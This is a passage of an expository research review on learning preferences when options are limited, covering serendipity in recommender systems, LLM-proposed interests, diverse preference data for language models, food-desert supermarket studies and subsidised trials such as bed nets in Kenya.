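With $\alpha$ at 0.5, entropy regularisation reached the same topic diversity as the reward multiplier, about 0.86. But its serendipity fell from the baseline's 0.037 to 0.033, while the multiplier's rose to 0.044. Adding unwanted items from many topics makes a list diverse without helping anyone find a new interest. The multiplier hardly changed novelty, and Chen and colleagues conclude that obscure items are not necessarily more serendipitous than popular ones. This fits the grocery case, where the household lacks something most other people buy every week.

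Both changes reduced accuracy, to 0.053 and 0.063, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have rejected them. But in live tests on a platform with billions of users, the multiplier improved the platform's main measure of enjoyment, and people came back on more days. Over six weeks, users with the multiplier engaged with more topics each week than the control group did, and the gap kept growing. In a separate two-week test, adding the markers raised enjoyment again and turned more casual users, who were active on one to four days in a fortnight, into what the platform calls core users.

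Chen and colleagues suggest that serendipity explains why the multiplier increased enjoyment. Entropy regularisation matched the multiplier on diversity at 0.5 and nearly matched it on accuracy at 0.1, but neither setting significantly increased enjoyment. This supports their explanation, though the evidence comes from very few comparisons. The kind of novelty also matters. When they rewarded items from a new content provider instead of a new topic, that form of serendipity rose from 0.078 to 0.087, but enjoyment did not change.

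Some of the discoveries were probably old interests. The live test counted a topic as new if the user had not engaged with it for seven days. In training, 19% of examples met that rule, but only 12% would have met it with a one-year window, so the user had engaged with more than a third of the "new" interests within the past year.

The authors worked for the company that ran the platform, and they measured the outcome with the platform's own metric, which they do not define. More frequent visits benefit the platform but may not benefit the visitor. The participants were also ordinary users of a huge service, not people selected because something had narrowed their choices. The widening range of topics therefore shows that a recommender can lead people to choose from more of a large catalogue, but not whether it would work as well for people whose choices had been narrowed. It also doesn't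 show whether users discovered preferences they already had or formed new ones.

### What people say about surprising recommendations

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019; a different Chen), in *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, surveyed shoppers on Mobile Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. Each volunteer saw one product, picked by one of four randomly assigned algorithms, and answered questions about it. After the researchers removed invalid responses and outliers, 2,348 people remained.

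One algorithm picked the products with the most clicks. Another favoured products that similar shoppers had clicked. A novelty-oriented algorithm looked for products in categories different from those the shopper had clicked, and a serendipity-oriented one refined this by using the order in which people clicked. The serendipity-oriented algorithm scored highest for satisfaction and intention to buy. People found the most-clicked products the most unexpected and the least satisfying. So a household may well be unpleasantly surprised if the app shows it something merely because it is popular elsewhere.

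Over 17% of the people who had seen a serendipity-oriented recommendation went back to the product later the same day, compared with 6.1% for the novelty-oriented algorithm, 1.0% for the one based on similar shoppers and zero for popular products. The researchers caution that the recommendation may not have caused these visits.

Serendipity itself may not have caused the satisfaction. The winning algorithm's products also scored highest for relevance and timeliness, so the algorithm may have satisfied people because it was better overall. In the researchers' statistical model, serendipity predicted satisfaction about as strongly as relevance and timeliness did, while novelty added little. But the survey measured serendipity by asking whether the product was "a pleasant surprise", and people who are pleased with a product are more likely to be satisfied with it.

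Timeliness was the strongest predictor of a pleasant surprise, ahead of relevance, unexpectedness and novelty, but none of the three formulas includes it. For the household, an offer of carrots the day after its weekly shop could fail only because of its timing. The serendipity-oriented algorithm satisfied people significantly more than the similar-shopper and novelty-oriented ones, but only among the more curious half of participants. Almost all the participants had clicked on more than 100 products in the previous three months, so they had plenty of options.

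Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, asked 475 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, about films they had recently rated. The researchers combined two meanings of novelty with four of unexpectedness to get eight definitions of serendipity. A film could be unexpected, for example, because the user had not expected to enjoy it, because it differed from what she usually watched, or because she would not have found it alone. For most kinds of serendipity, users were more likely to agree that a serendipitous film had broadened their preferences. One form of unexpectedness was associated with lower satisfaction.

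The Taobao researchers say this earlier study found no effect of serendipity on satisfaction, which seems to conflict with their own result. The difference may arise because Kotkov and colleagues asked only about films that people had rated at least 3.5 stars out of 5. Most participants were glad to have seen these films, which left little room for satisfaction to vary. Because it left out lower-rated films, the study also can't show how often a surprising film disappoints. Participants also had to recall, sometimes many months later, what they had expected before watching.

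People can report broader preferences without feeling that they have had a serendipitous experience. *RecField* (2026) tested a tool for arranging films on a map, with and without recommendations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how serendipitous they found the tool, but the group with recommendations rated its favourite films higher for broadening preferences. *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), an interview study, describes the experience as coming across something unintentionally and finding it fortuitous, refreshing and enriching, which is a much higher standard than clicking on a new topic. The lower standard may be more useful for a household that has never had fresh vegetables, since carrots can be worth having even if discovering them doesn't feel serendipitous.

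### Language models that propose new interests

A recommender trained on a log learns which new interests tend to follow old ones among people who had the chance to develop them. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) argues that this keeps even exploration models, including Su and colleagues' neural linear bandit, subject to the feedback loop. If nobody in the app's villages has ever moved from tinned to fresh vegetables, the log contains no example of the move. A language model might still suggest fresh vegetables, because it has learned from text about how people cook elsewhere.

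*LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) describes an early system of this type. A language model proposes a topic, and a conventional recommender finds items that fit it. *User Feedback Alignment* (2025) adjusts the proposals using user feedback, and *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) uses a model that can process video as well as text. Both 2025 papers report more novel recommendations in live tests on a short-video platform.

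Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, describe a more recent version at Google that works as follows:

1. The system sorts the videos a person has watched into groups and takes a few titles from each.
2. A language model describes the interest behind each group.
3. For each of these interests, it suggests three that are related but new.
4. The system picks one existing and one suggested interest at random and searches for matching videos that suit the person.
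5. A separate ranking system decides which of these videos to show.

In a live test of more than 30 days, the number of topics that people engaged with rose by a statistically significant but tiny 0.04%, or one extra topic for every 2,500. This was an improvement on a production system that the company had already optimised heavily, and the ranking stage limited how often the new topics appeared. Videos from suggested interests appeared 41% less often than videos from existing ones, though people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared.

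Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking system is poor at surfacing new material that people would like. That may be true, but the system also selected which suggestions to show, and those were probably unusually promising, so showing more might lower the average. With both figures combined, suggested interests still produced about a third fewer views than existing ones.

The design has drawbacks for constrained users. Every suggestion builds on something the person already watches, so a grocery version that started from tinned sweetcorn might suggest sweetcorn chowder long before a salad. The system also excludes anyone without enough viewing history. To save money and time, Wang and colleagues used the smaller of two models they had trained, even though an automatic grader had scored its suggestions as less creative.

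### The same problem in preference data for language models

In RLHF, people cannot show that they want a kind of answer they are never offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday chatbot prompts. The researchers had selected the answers to express different values, such as secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, they leaned almost exclusively towards secular and self-expression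 values, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' scores.

Drawing several answers from a model does not solve this, because each draw is independent and tends towards the same values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values.

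Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set, as a determinantal point process does for products. They found it was enough to ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

They then tested whether a model could learn each set of values from comparisons between such answers. When the answers were sampled independently, fine-tuned models beat their original versions little more often than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. Another language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test measured what a model could learn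 from each set of options, not how satisfied real people would be. Zhang and colleagues also used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people.

Asking the model to be diverse can only produce the differences it associates with diversity, and some people may want an answer unlike any of the four. Still, a different prompt was enough to get the model to write the missing answers.

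### When the whole catalogue is narrow

A grocery depot that stocks only non-perishable goods has no such reserve. Suppose it carries 300 products in 20 topics, and the household has bought from only one of those topics. If the app gets the household to try dried lentils, then biscuits, then washing powder, the app's serendipity score will be excellent, and the household's range of topics will widen week after week, as happened in the live test of the reward multiplier. But the app still won't have shown the household any fresh vegetables, because the depot doesn't stock them.

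The measures can't reveal this gap because they are calculated from the catalogue. Chen, Wang and colleagues built their topics from records of which items people chose one after another, so a kind of food that nobody could buy would have no topic. A product with no buyers has infinite self-information, so fresh carrots would count as the most novel product the app could offer, but the app doesn't calculate self-information for products it doesn't stock.

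A language model could at least name fresh carrots. But a system like that of Wang and colleagues would then search the catalogue for related items, and the closest match would probably be tinned carrots. If the household bought them, the app would record its suggestion as a success. A more useful system would list the suggestions that had no close match and give the list to whoever decides what the depot stocks.

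## Opening access: what supermarkets in food deserts changed

Suppose the depot's managers act on that list and start stocking fresh vegetables. The household can now order carrots at an ordinary price, but it gets no free sample or encouragement to try them. Supermarkets that open in food deserts are the closest large-scale test of this kind of option expansion. Governments in the United States have subsidised many of them, hoping that people would eat better if they could buy better food nearby.

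*Moving Beyond "Food Deserts"* distinguishes two ways a new supermarket might increase purchases of healthy food. The store could supply people who already want healthy food but can't easily get it, or it could create demand among people who have had little exposure to it. Purchases should rise soon after the store opens if many people already want the food, but new demand could take years to develop.

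### What happened when a supermarket opened nearby

Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019), in *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, studied supermarket openings across the United States. They combined the opening dates and locations of 6,721 supermarkets, including large grocery stores, supercentres and warehouse clubs, with purchase records from households that scan the barcodes of their groceries for the market research company Nielsen. About 39,000 households took part each year from 2004 to 2006, and about 61,000 a year from 2007 to 2016.

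They scored each household's groceries on a Health Index, adapted from the US government's standard measure of diet quality. The index adds points for fruit, vegetables, whole grains and similar foods, and subtracts points for added sugar, salt, saturated fat and refined grains. One point is one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between households. The richest quarter of households scored 0.56 points higher than the poorest quarter, after adjustment for household size and age. Poor areas also had fewer places to buy healthy food. Weighted by population, 55% of zip codes with a median income below $25,000 had no supermarket, compared with 24% of all zip codes.

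To find out whether the missing supermarkets caused the gap in diet, Allcott and colleagues compared each household with itself before and after an opening. In simplified form, they estimated

$$Y_{it} = \tau_1 S^{0\text{–}10}_{it} + \tau_2 S^{10\text{–}15}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \mu_t + \phi_i + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is household $i$'s Health Index in quarter $t$. The two $S$ terms count the supermarkets that have opened within ten minutes' drive and between ten and fifteen minutes away, so $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the effects of one more store at each distance. $X_{it}$ covers changes in the household's income and other circumstances, $\mu_t$ covers regional trends, $\phi_i$ covers whatever stays the same about the household in its current home, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. Openings are not random, because chains choose where to build, but it seems unlikely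 that a chain could time an opening for the exact quarter in which nearby households were about to change their diets anyway.

Households within ten minutes' drive of a new supermarket shifted about $1.50 of every $100 they spent on groceries to the chain that opened it, or $1.90 in food deserts. But supermarkets' combined share of spending hardly changed, so most of that money came from other supermarkets. The Health Index rose by 0.005 for the poorest quarter of households and by 0.007 in food deserts, and neither rise was statistically distinguishable from zero. Stores ten to fifteen minutes away had a statistically significant effect in food deserts, but it was only 0.014.

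For the poorest quarter, the largest effect consistent with the data is about 0.019. Rich households had an average of 2.47 supermarkets in their zip codes and poor ones 2.03, a difference of 0.44. Local supermarkets can therefore explain at most

$$\frac{0.019 \times 0.44}{0.56} \approx 1.5\%$$

of the gap in diet between rich and poor. That figure is low partly because the average poor household has nearly as many supermarkets as the average rich one. It says less about households that have none. For them, the corresponding calculation is that one opening within ten minutes' drive would close at most about 4% of the gap.

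This is because most people in food deserts already shopped at supermarkets. Households in zip codes without one bought 85% of their groceries from supermarkets elsewhere. Americans travelled 5.2 miles on average to shop, or nearly 7 miles if they lived in a food desert, and made 90% of their shopping trips by car. The new stores mostly brought familiar options closer, which saved people time and travel. Allcott and colleagues consider this a more important benefit than any change in diet.

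An average could hide larger gains among people without cars. The purchase data are also incomplete, because most households scanned only items with barcodes and their records leave out fresh vegetables sold loose. In a subsample of 8,000 households that also recorded loose items, about 60% of the calories from fruit and vegetables came from packaged products. That share did not vary with income, so the omission probably doesn't distort the comparison of rich and poor much.

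### What happened when people moved

A neighbourhood could affect what people eat in other ways, such as through the habits of friends and neighbours. Allcott and colleagues tested whether households bought healthier groceries after moving to places where stores sold healthier groceries. They used data on about 20,000 moves between zip codes and 12,000 between counties.

Households changed in the expected direction, but on average they closed only about 5% of the difference between their old and new zip codes, or 11% of the difference between counties. The data are consistent with figures of up to 10% and 22%. The richest households lived in zip codes that scored 0.11 higher than those of the poorest, and in counties that scored 0.08 higher. Place therefore explains at most about 2% of the 0.56 gap between the richest and poorest households using zip codes (0.10 × 0.11 / 0.56), and about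 3% using counties. These are probably overestimates, because people who moved to healthier counties also tended to gain income, which might have improved their diets anyway.

Most households stayed in the panel for only a few years, so the study can't show what happens after ten or twenty. Allcott and colleagues report that a 2018 working paper by the economist Stefan Hut also found small effects soon after a move, but larger associations with local eating habits in the long run. This could be because people slowly adopt local tastes, or because those who like the local way of life are more likely to stay.

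Even if movers eventually adopted local habits completely, closing 100% of the difference between their old and new zip codes, place would account for only about 20% of the gap (0.11 / 0.56), or 14% using counties. This supports Allcott and colleagues, although a zip code average is a crude measure of exposure, since two households on the same street may have grown up eating very different food.

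### Separating supply from demand

Neither of these comparisons shows what would happen if poor households had the same products and prices as rich ones, so Allcott and colleagues built a model of grocery demand. For each quarter of the income distribution, it predicts how many calories a household buys from each of 45 product groups, such as milk or bread:

$$Y_j = \frac{\exp(\delta_j)}{p_j - \sum_c \tilde\beta_c\, a_{jc} - \xi}$$

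Here $p_j$ is the price per calorie of product group $j$, $a_{jc}$ is how much of dietary component $c$ (such as added sugar) the group contains per calorie, and $\tilde\beta_c$ is what the household would pay for that component. $\delta_j$ measures how much the household favours the product group as a whole, and $\xi$ stands for characteristics missing from the data. The more a household values what a product group contains, the smaller the denominator and the more of that group the household buys.

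Prices are hard to use in such a model because shops may charge more for things that local people like. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in supply costs between chains. If one chain can supply pizza cheaply and another can supply apples cheaply, an area's prices will depend partly on which chain dominates there, whatever its residents prefer.

They then changed the poorest households' circumstances in the model one at a time. Giving these households the prices that the richest quarter faced made almost no difference to the gap in diet. Giving them the same products as well closed 9% of the gap. The rest disappeared only when they also had the richest quarter's preferences. In other versions of the model, supply accounted for between 7% and 12% of the gap, so the usual summary is 10% supply and 90% demand.

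Allcott and colleagues treat demand as something policy can change. Education accounted for about 20% of the relationship between income and demand for healthy groceries, and scores on a nutrition quiz for another 14%. These are correlations, so teaching people about nutrition might have a smaller effect. The model also predicts that a subsidy for healthy food costing $11 billion a year, about 15% of the budget for the main US food assistance programme, would make the poorest households' groceries as healthy as those of the richest. A subsidy of only $84 million a year would have the same effect as one extra supermarket near every poor household. Their case against opening supermarkets to improve diets is therefore strong, especially for a country where most people drive to the shops.

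### What the 90% includes

In the model, the 90% attributed to "demand" covers everything that remains once prices and products are equal. Some of that has little to do with taste, so the figure alone doesn't show that poor households can get healthy food and don't want it.

Money is part of the reason richer households would pay more for healthy groceries. The model defines $\tilde\beta_c$ as $\beta_c/\lambda$, where $\beta_c$ is how much a household values a dietary component and $\lambda$ is how much it values an extra dollar. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the richest quarter of households would pay $1.14 more per 1,000 calories for groceries with the best possible Health Index score than for those with the worst, while the poorest quarter would pay $0.43 more. Two households that valued healthy food equally would show this difference if a dollar mattered 2.65 times as much to the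 poorer one. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because dividing by $\lambda$ can't turn a liking into a dislike, and the poorest quarter would pay a tiny amount for added sugar while the richest would pay to avoid it.

Unmeasured features of the food are another part. Fresh vegetables spoil and take time to prepare, so an apparent dislike of vegetables may be a dislike of waste or chopping. Allcott and colleagues checked this by adding shelf life and convenience to the model. The amount people would pay for a healthy diet fell to $0.63 for rich households and $0.20 for poor ones, still a ratio of about three to one. They count all of $\xi$ as demand, though they acknowledge that it mixes supply with preferences.

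For a preference learner, the model's most important omission is past exposure. The model estimates preferences shaped by what people have eaten so far, then holds them fixed while the supply improves. It can't represent a household that would come to want carrots by eating them. Delaney and colleagues' theory predicts that households that can't afford a failed dinner will avoid unfamiliar food. The model will treat these households as having little demand for fresh vegetables.

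Habit and inattention could have a similar effect. Levine (2023), in a dissertation on grocery purchases, found that having shopped at a store makes people much more likely to return to it, which affects what they eat. Having bought a brand did not have the same effect on brand choice. Hut and Oster (2022) found that households generally did not improve their diets, even after a member was diagnosed with a disease. The few that improved a great deal tended to start with diets concentrated in a small number of foods, and they changed only a few items. Hut and Oster suggest that paying attention to one's diet takes effort. If people rarely reconsider their groceries even after a diagnosis, their failure to respond to a new shop is weak evidence that they have compared its vegetables with their usual food and prefer what they usually eat.

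The model can't separate a considered preference from a lack of money, time or experience, but that doesn't show that exposure accounts for a large part of the 90%. Studies that followed particular communities or supplied the food directly offer some help in separating these explanations.

### Studies of single stores

A 41,000-square-foot grocery store opened in a poor Philadelphia neighbourhood in December 2009. Cummins, Flint and Matthews (2014), in *New Neighborhood Grocery Store Increased Awareness Of Food Access*, surveyed residents by telephone in 2006 and 2010, along with residents of a similar neighbourhood that got no new store. About half the residents used the new store, and 27% made it their main one. They rated their access to food more highly than before, but compared with the other neighbourhood, they did not eat more fruit and vegetables or lose weight.

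The study was a weak test of what a new option can do. Every household already lived within a mile and a half of a full-service store, and the follow-up survey began only six months after the opening. The sample was also small, and the published figures for fruit and vegetables imply a standard error of about 0.25 items a day. If everyone who made the new store their main one had eaten half an item more a day, the neighbourhood's average would have risen by only 0.13, far too little for the survey to detect. Cummins and colleagues mention reasons from earlier research why people might stay with their old shops, including the informal credit that some of those shops offer and worries that more choice would strain the household budget.

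The results in the Bronx were similar. In the summer of 2011, a supermarket subsidised by New York City opened in the Morrisania neighbourhood, where 94% of parents already relied on local supermarkets or discount stores. Five weeks after the opening, 13% of parents said they shopped at the new store at least sometimes. A year later, fruit and vegetables had not become more available in Morrisania homes relative to those in a similar neighbourhood nearby.

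Pittsburgh's Hill District got a full-service supermarket in 2013, after decades without one. Residents then ate fewer calories and less sugar, according to RAND's *Opening Supermarket in Food Desert Changes Diet and Neighborhood Perceptions* (2015). But the changes were unrelated to whether people used the store, and *A New Supermarket in a Food Desert* (Dubowitz, Ghosh-Dastidar and colleagues, 2015) found no significant improvement in weight or in intake of fruit, vegetables or whole grains. The opening may have led people to think about their diets, or something else in the neighbourhood may have changed at the same time. Here too, the store may have added little that people lacked. In WESA's local radio report *Former food desert access doesn't always inspire better nutrition*, a worker at the store's deli counter recalled that everyone in the Hill District used to shop on the South Side.

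If the stores changed little because people already had other supermarkets, the effects should be larger where they didn't. Some evidence supports this, but it isn't strong. In Leeds, England, *Do Natural Experiments of Changes in Neighborhood Built Environment Impact Physical Activity and Diet?* (2018) reports larger increases in fruit and vegetable intake among people who switched to a new supermarket from a budget or limited-range shop, and among those who lived within 500 metres. But that study had no control group, and a controlled study in Glasgow found no net increase. *Examining the effectiveness of place-based interventions to improve public health* (2021) describes a store that opened in a neighbourhood with no other food shop within walking distance. Body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, fell there and rose in a comparison town, but the reviewers judged that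 study to have a high risk of bias.

### What happened when researchers delivered the food

When a new store opens, people still have to choose, buy and cook unfamiliar food by themselves. In *Changing Dietary Habits Early in Life*, Belot, Berlin and colleagues (2022) removed most of that work. They recruited 285 low-income families in Edinburgh and Colchester with a child between two and six years old. Each family's group depended on the date of its first visit, and the dates were randomly assigned to groups. One group received free ingredients and recipes for five family dinners a week for twelve weeks. A nutritionist chose simple dishes that families could afford to keep cooking. A second group received healthy snacks for the children, and had to eat at regular times and avoid snacking between meals. A control group carried on as usual.

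The dinners lowered children's BMI by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the control group, and after three years it was 0.34 standard deviations lower. The children also ate less added sugar for roughly two years. The snack rules lowered BMI too, but that effect faded. Adults' diets and weight hardly changed in either group.

However, when the children rated 20 foods and five of the recipes with smiley faces, their ratings showed no lasting shift towards healthy food. If anything, they seemed to like sweets more, which Belot and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that restricting a food can make children value it more. In the third year, the researchers asked each child to choose between a low-calorie item and a high-calorie one four times. A child who picked the low-calorie item had a two-in-three chance of getting it, compared with one in three for the high-calorie one. Children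 from the three groups made similar choices.

Belot and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that parents bought fewer sweets. A preference learner trained only on what these children ate would probably infer that they had come to like sugar somewhat less, when in fact their parents were buying less of it. The evidence on tastes is less settled than the evidence on weight, since an earlier version of the study, *The Formation and Malleability of Dietary Habits* (2018), had reported some signs that the children's preferences changed. The trial is also a poor test of whether tasting the same food many times makes a child like it, because families cooked new recipes every week. Still, it gave families far more exposure than any supermarket opening did, and it provides no good evidence that exposure formed a taste for healthy food.

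### What a learner can conclude when nothing changes

Suppose the depot has now stocked carrots for ten weeks, and the household has ordered only tins. The choice model from the peanut example would count each order as a considered rejection of carrots and give a probability close to 1 that the household prefers tins.

That would be a mistake if the household has never tried them. Let $q_L$ be the chance that it would have ordered carrots in those ten weeks if it is the sort of household that would like them, and $q_D$ the chance if it is not. Seeing no order multiplies the odds that it would like them by

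$$\frac{1-q_L}{1-q_D}.$$

A household with no idea about its taste for carrots is equally likely to try them whether or not it would like them, so $q_L$ equals $q_D$ and ten weeks without an order provide no evidence. If it has some idea, so that $q_L$ is 30% and $q_D$ is 20%, the odds that it would like them fall from 1 to 0.875, which is a 47% chance.

The app should draw firmer conclusions about its own policy. If many households ignore the carrots, stocking them has not been enough, and the American evidence suggests this will often happen. To find out why, the app would need to check whether those households saw the carrots, whether they could afford them and whether they already bought fresh vegetables elsewhere.

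Purchases at other shops can also mislead the app in the opposite direction. The supermarkets that opened in food deserts gained customers whose diets stayed much the same. Based only on a new store's own sales, households would have seemed to start buying vegetables that they had been buying across town for years. Allcott and colleagues could tell the difference because their panel recorded purchases from every shop, but a grocery app can't unless it asks users what they buy elsewhere.

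Households that order carrots and then go back to tinned food have tried both, so their choices are better evidence of their own tastes. But those choices may still be a poor guide to the tastes of households that did not order them.

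## Paying for the first try: subsidised trials and learning by using

A household that has never ordered fresh carrots may be holding back because it doesn't know whether a first bag will be worth the money. Carrots are an experience good, a product whose value people can learn only by using it. The household can read the weight and price on the label, but not whether the children will eat the carrots or whether it can finish a bag before it spoils. One dinner may be enough to find out the first, while the second may take weeks of ordinary cooking. Economists call this process learning by using. A discount or a free first bag shifts part of the cost of the risk to whoever pays for the subsidy.

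### How a cheap first try can affect later purchases

In a simple model, a household buys something new if the value it expects, minus the trouble it expects, is more than the price:

$$E[V] - E[T] > p_1$$

Here $V$ is what a bag of carrots is worth to the household, $T$ is the trouble of using it (such as peeling, chopping and waste) and $p_1$ is the price of the first bag, all in money. After trying the carrots, the household has new estimates, marked $E'$. It buys again at the later price $p_2$ if

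$$E'[V] - E'[T] > p_2 + A.$$

$A$ stands for anchoring, in which people treat a price they have seen before as a reference point. Someone who got her first bag of carrots for almost nothing may experience the ordinary price as a loss and refuse to pay it, even if she likes them.

Suppose a bag normally costs $1, and a voucher cuts the price of the first one to 30 cents. The table gives five possible outcomes for households that use the voucher. Each value is what the bag is worth to the household minus the trouble it causes them.

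| Outcome | Expected value | Value after trying | Later price | Buys later if it had no voucher | Buys later after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pleasant surprise | $0.70 | $1.50 | $1.00 | No | Yes |
| Small pleasant surprise | $0.70 | $0.90 | $1.00 | No | No |
| Disappointment | $0.70 | $0.40 | $1.00 | No | No |
| Disappointment, then a price cut | $0.70 | $0.40 | $0.60 | Yes | No |
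| No surprise, but anchoring worth 20 cents | $1.10 | $1.10 | $1.00 | Yes | No |

A disappointing trial lowers later purchases only among households that would have bought the product later without trying it. Among households that would never have paid $1, the app would record no orders either from those that disliked the carrots or from those that liked them a little more than they expected.

The table assumes that one bag settles the matter, which is often untrue. If a household expects a value of $m$ and its first experience is worth $x$, a sensible new estimate lies somewhere between the two:

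$$m' = m + k(x - m)$$

The weight $k$ is close to 1 when a single try is a reliable guide and close to 0 when it is not. Suppose the household expected a dinner worth 70 cents, gets one worth $1.50, and gives that dinner a weight of 0.25 because it might have been lucky with the recipe. Its estimate rises to only 90 cents, so it does not reorder. If a second free bag goes equally well, the combined weight rises to 0.4 by standard statistical reasoning, and the estimate rises to $1.02. That is just enough for the household to reorder, so a trial limited to one free bag would have looked like a failure even though a second bag would have won the customer.

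### Bed nets in Kenya

Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, tested whether a subsidised trial raises later demand. She worked in a poor district of western Kenya where malaria spreads all year. The trial used the Olyset, an insecticide-treated bed net that was sturdier and more comfortable than the nets people knew. Although 80% of the households already owned a bed net, the Olyset was not on sale in the area.

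Dupas gave vouchers for the Olyset net to 1,120 households in six rural areas. A random draw set the price on each voucher, from zero to $3.80, which was about two days' pay for casual farm work. Households had three months to use the voucher at a local shop. At $3.80, 7% bought the net, compared with about 30% at prices just above $1.50, 55% at $1.40 and 70% at 60 cents. When the net was free, 98% took it.

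In this case, buyers who had paid less were no less likely to use their nets, contrary to some aid workers' worry that people who pay little for a thing will not use it. A year later, about 90% of the households with a free voucher had taken the net and said they were using it, compared with fewer than 10% of those with the most expensive vouchers.

After twelve months, Dupas returned to four of the six areas, as her budget could not cover them all, and offered every household another Olyset for $2.30. The households had not known that this offer was coming. Those that had faced a price of 75 cents or less in the first year were 7.2 percentage points more likely to buy than those that had faced a higher price, a rise of 49% on a base of about 15%. The estimate in her regression table is 6.8 points, with a wide 95% range of about −1 to +15. The data are therefore stronger evidence against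 a large fall in demand than for a rise.

The comparison probably understates what people learned. An Olyset net lasts four or five years, so most households that had received a large subsidy still had a good net when they were deciding whether to buy a second, while most of the others were deciding whether to buy their first. A second net is usually worth less than a first, so even equal purchase rates would have suggested that owners had come to value the nets more. By the end, the households with large subsidies were three times as likely as the others to own two Olysets.

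Owners' survey answers fit this explanation. Ninety per cent rated the Olyset better than their earlier nets. Two months after buying it, 37% gave comfort as a reason and 26% gave protection from illness. After a year, the figure for comfort was the same, but the figure for protection had risen to 40%. People can judge comfort in a night or two, but they need a malaria season to notice that the family has been ill less often.

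### Separating learning from anchoring

If learning raised demand and anchoring lowered it, the purchase rates would show only the difference. Dupas therefore built a model containing both. In slightly altered notation, a household that already owns an Olyset and now faces a higher price buys another if

$$(\mu + l)\,\gamma\,s > \varepsilon + b\,p_2 + \lambda r\,(p_2 - p_1).$$

The left side is the expected benefit, where $\mu$ is how good the household thought the net was before owning one, $l$ is how much it has since revised that opinion, $\gamma$ is the local malaria risk, and $s$ is the usefulness of a second net relative to a first. On the right, $\varepsilon$ represents the household's circumstances at the time and $b$ is the importance of money. The last term represents anchoring, which grows with the gap between the two prices. In that term, $r$ measures the strength of anchoring,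 and $\lambda$ allows a price rise to hurt more than an equal price cut pleases.

Two features of the experiment help to separate $l$ from $r$. A household learns from long use only if it got a net, but the price on its first voucher could become an anchor whether or not it bought one. The random draw also gave some households many neighbours with subsidised nets and others few. This changed the local malaria risk, and so the benefit of a good net, without changing the prices those households faced.

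Dupas estimates that owning a net for a year raised people's opinion of its quality by 41%, which increased demand as much as cutting the second price from $2.30 to about $1.60 would have. Her estimate of $r$ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and she concludes that people did not anchor on the subsidised price.

That conclusion seems too strong. For a household whose first net was free, her central estimate of $r$ has the same effect as adding about 25 cents to the second price. At the upper end of the 95% range, the effect is about 65 cents, almost enough to cancel the learning. The experiment was also less likely to cause anchoring than many giveaways are. The vouchers showed the full retail price, which a grocery app could easily copy by printing the ordinary price on a free bag. Households may also have noticed that their neighbours had been offered different prices,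 which would have made any one price less memorable.

The size of the learning effect depends on assumptions too. Dupas assumed that a second net is worth 85% as much as a first. If it were worth just as much, about half the learning would produce the same demand from owners. And if nets did not protect neighbours, the model could no longer distinguish learning through long use from anchoring.

### Why neighbours' nets reduced later demand

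Households seem to have heard about the Olyset from their neighbours. In the first year, a household was 22 percentage points more likely to buy one if all the study households within 500 metres had received a large subsidy than if none had. Those neighbours usually collected their nets within weeks, so others had time to hear about the nets before their own vouchers expired.

In the second year, the relationship reversed, and the same difference in neighbours' subsidies made a household 18 points less likely to buy. Dupas's explanation is that treated nets kill mosquitoes, so when enough households use them, the malaria risk falls for everyone nearby and another net is worth less. Reported malaria was lower among people with more subsidised neighbours, but the study was too small to distinguish that difference from chance. The 18-point drop is also uncertain, as it loses statistical significance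 after correcting for the overlap between nearby households' surroundings.

If the explanation is right, people bought fewer nets because they needed them less. A preference learner with only the sales data would wrongly conclude that they had come to like nets less. It could make the same mistake about carrots if the app sent free boxes to half a village and the recipients shared what they couldn't finish with the other half.

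### When a trial brings bad news

Kremer and Miguel (2007), in *The Illusion of Sustainability*, studied a product that lost support as people learned about it. A charity's programme gave Kenyan schoolchildren drugs against intestinal worms, which infected more than 90% of pupils in the area. The programme covered 75 schools in three groups, which started treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001.

In 2001, the charity began charging families in 25 randomly chosen schools an average of about 30 cents per child. Only 18% of the surveyed families in those schools had a child take the drugs, compared with 75% where treatment stayed free. The schools that charged had all received free treatment before, so families may have anchored on a price of zero. As Dupas points out, no school charged from the start, so nobody knows how many families would have paid without the free years.

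The evidence about friends and relatives is more informative. Kremer and Miguel asked parents whom they talked to and which schools those people's children attended. The timing of treatment was effectively random, so among parents with the same number of contacts, the number at schools that had started early was effectively random too. Each additional contact at an early school made a parent's children 3.1 percentage points less likely to take the drugs. Contacts of contacts had a similar effect, which suggests that information was spreading.

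Parents who had finished primary school soon became less optimistic about the drugs. Before treatment reached the schools that started last, 59% of these parents thought the drugs very effective. Several months after it began, 45% did. Medical evidence shows that the drugs kill worms, but children soon pick up new ones, and the treatment can cause stomach ache or vomiting for a day. About three quarters of its benefit goes to other people, through reduced transmission. So although families' refusals suggest strongly that they would pay little for the drugs, they are a poor guide to what deworming is worth to a community.

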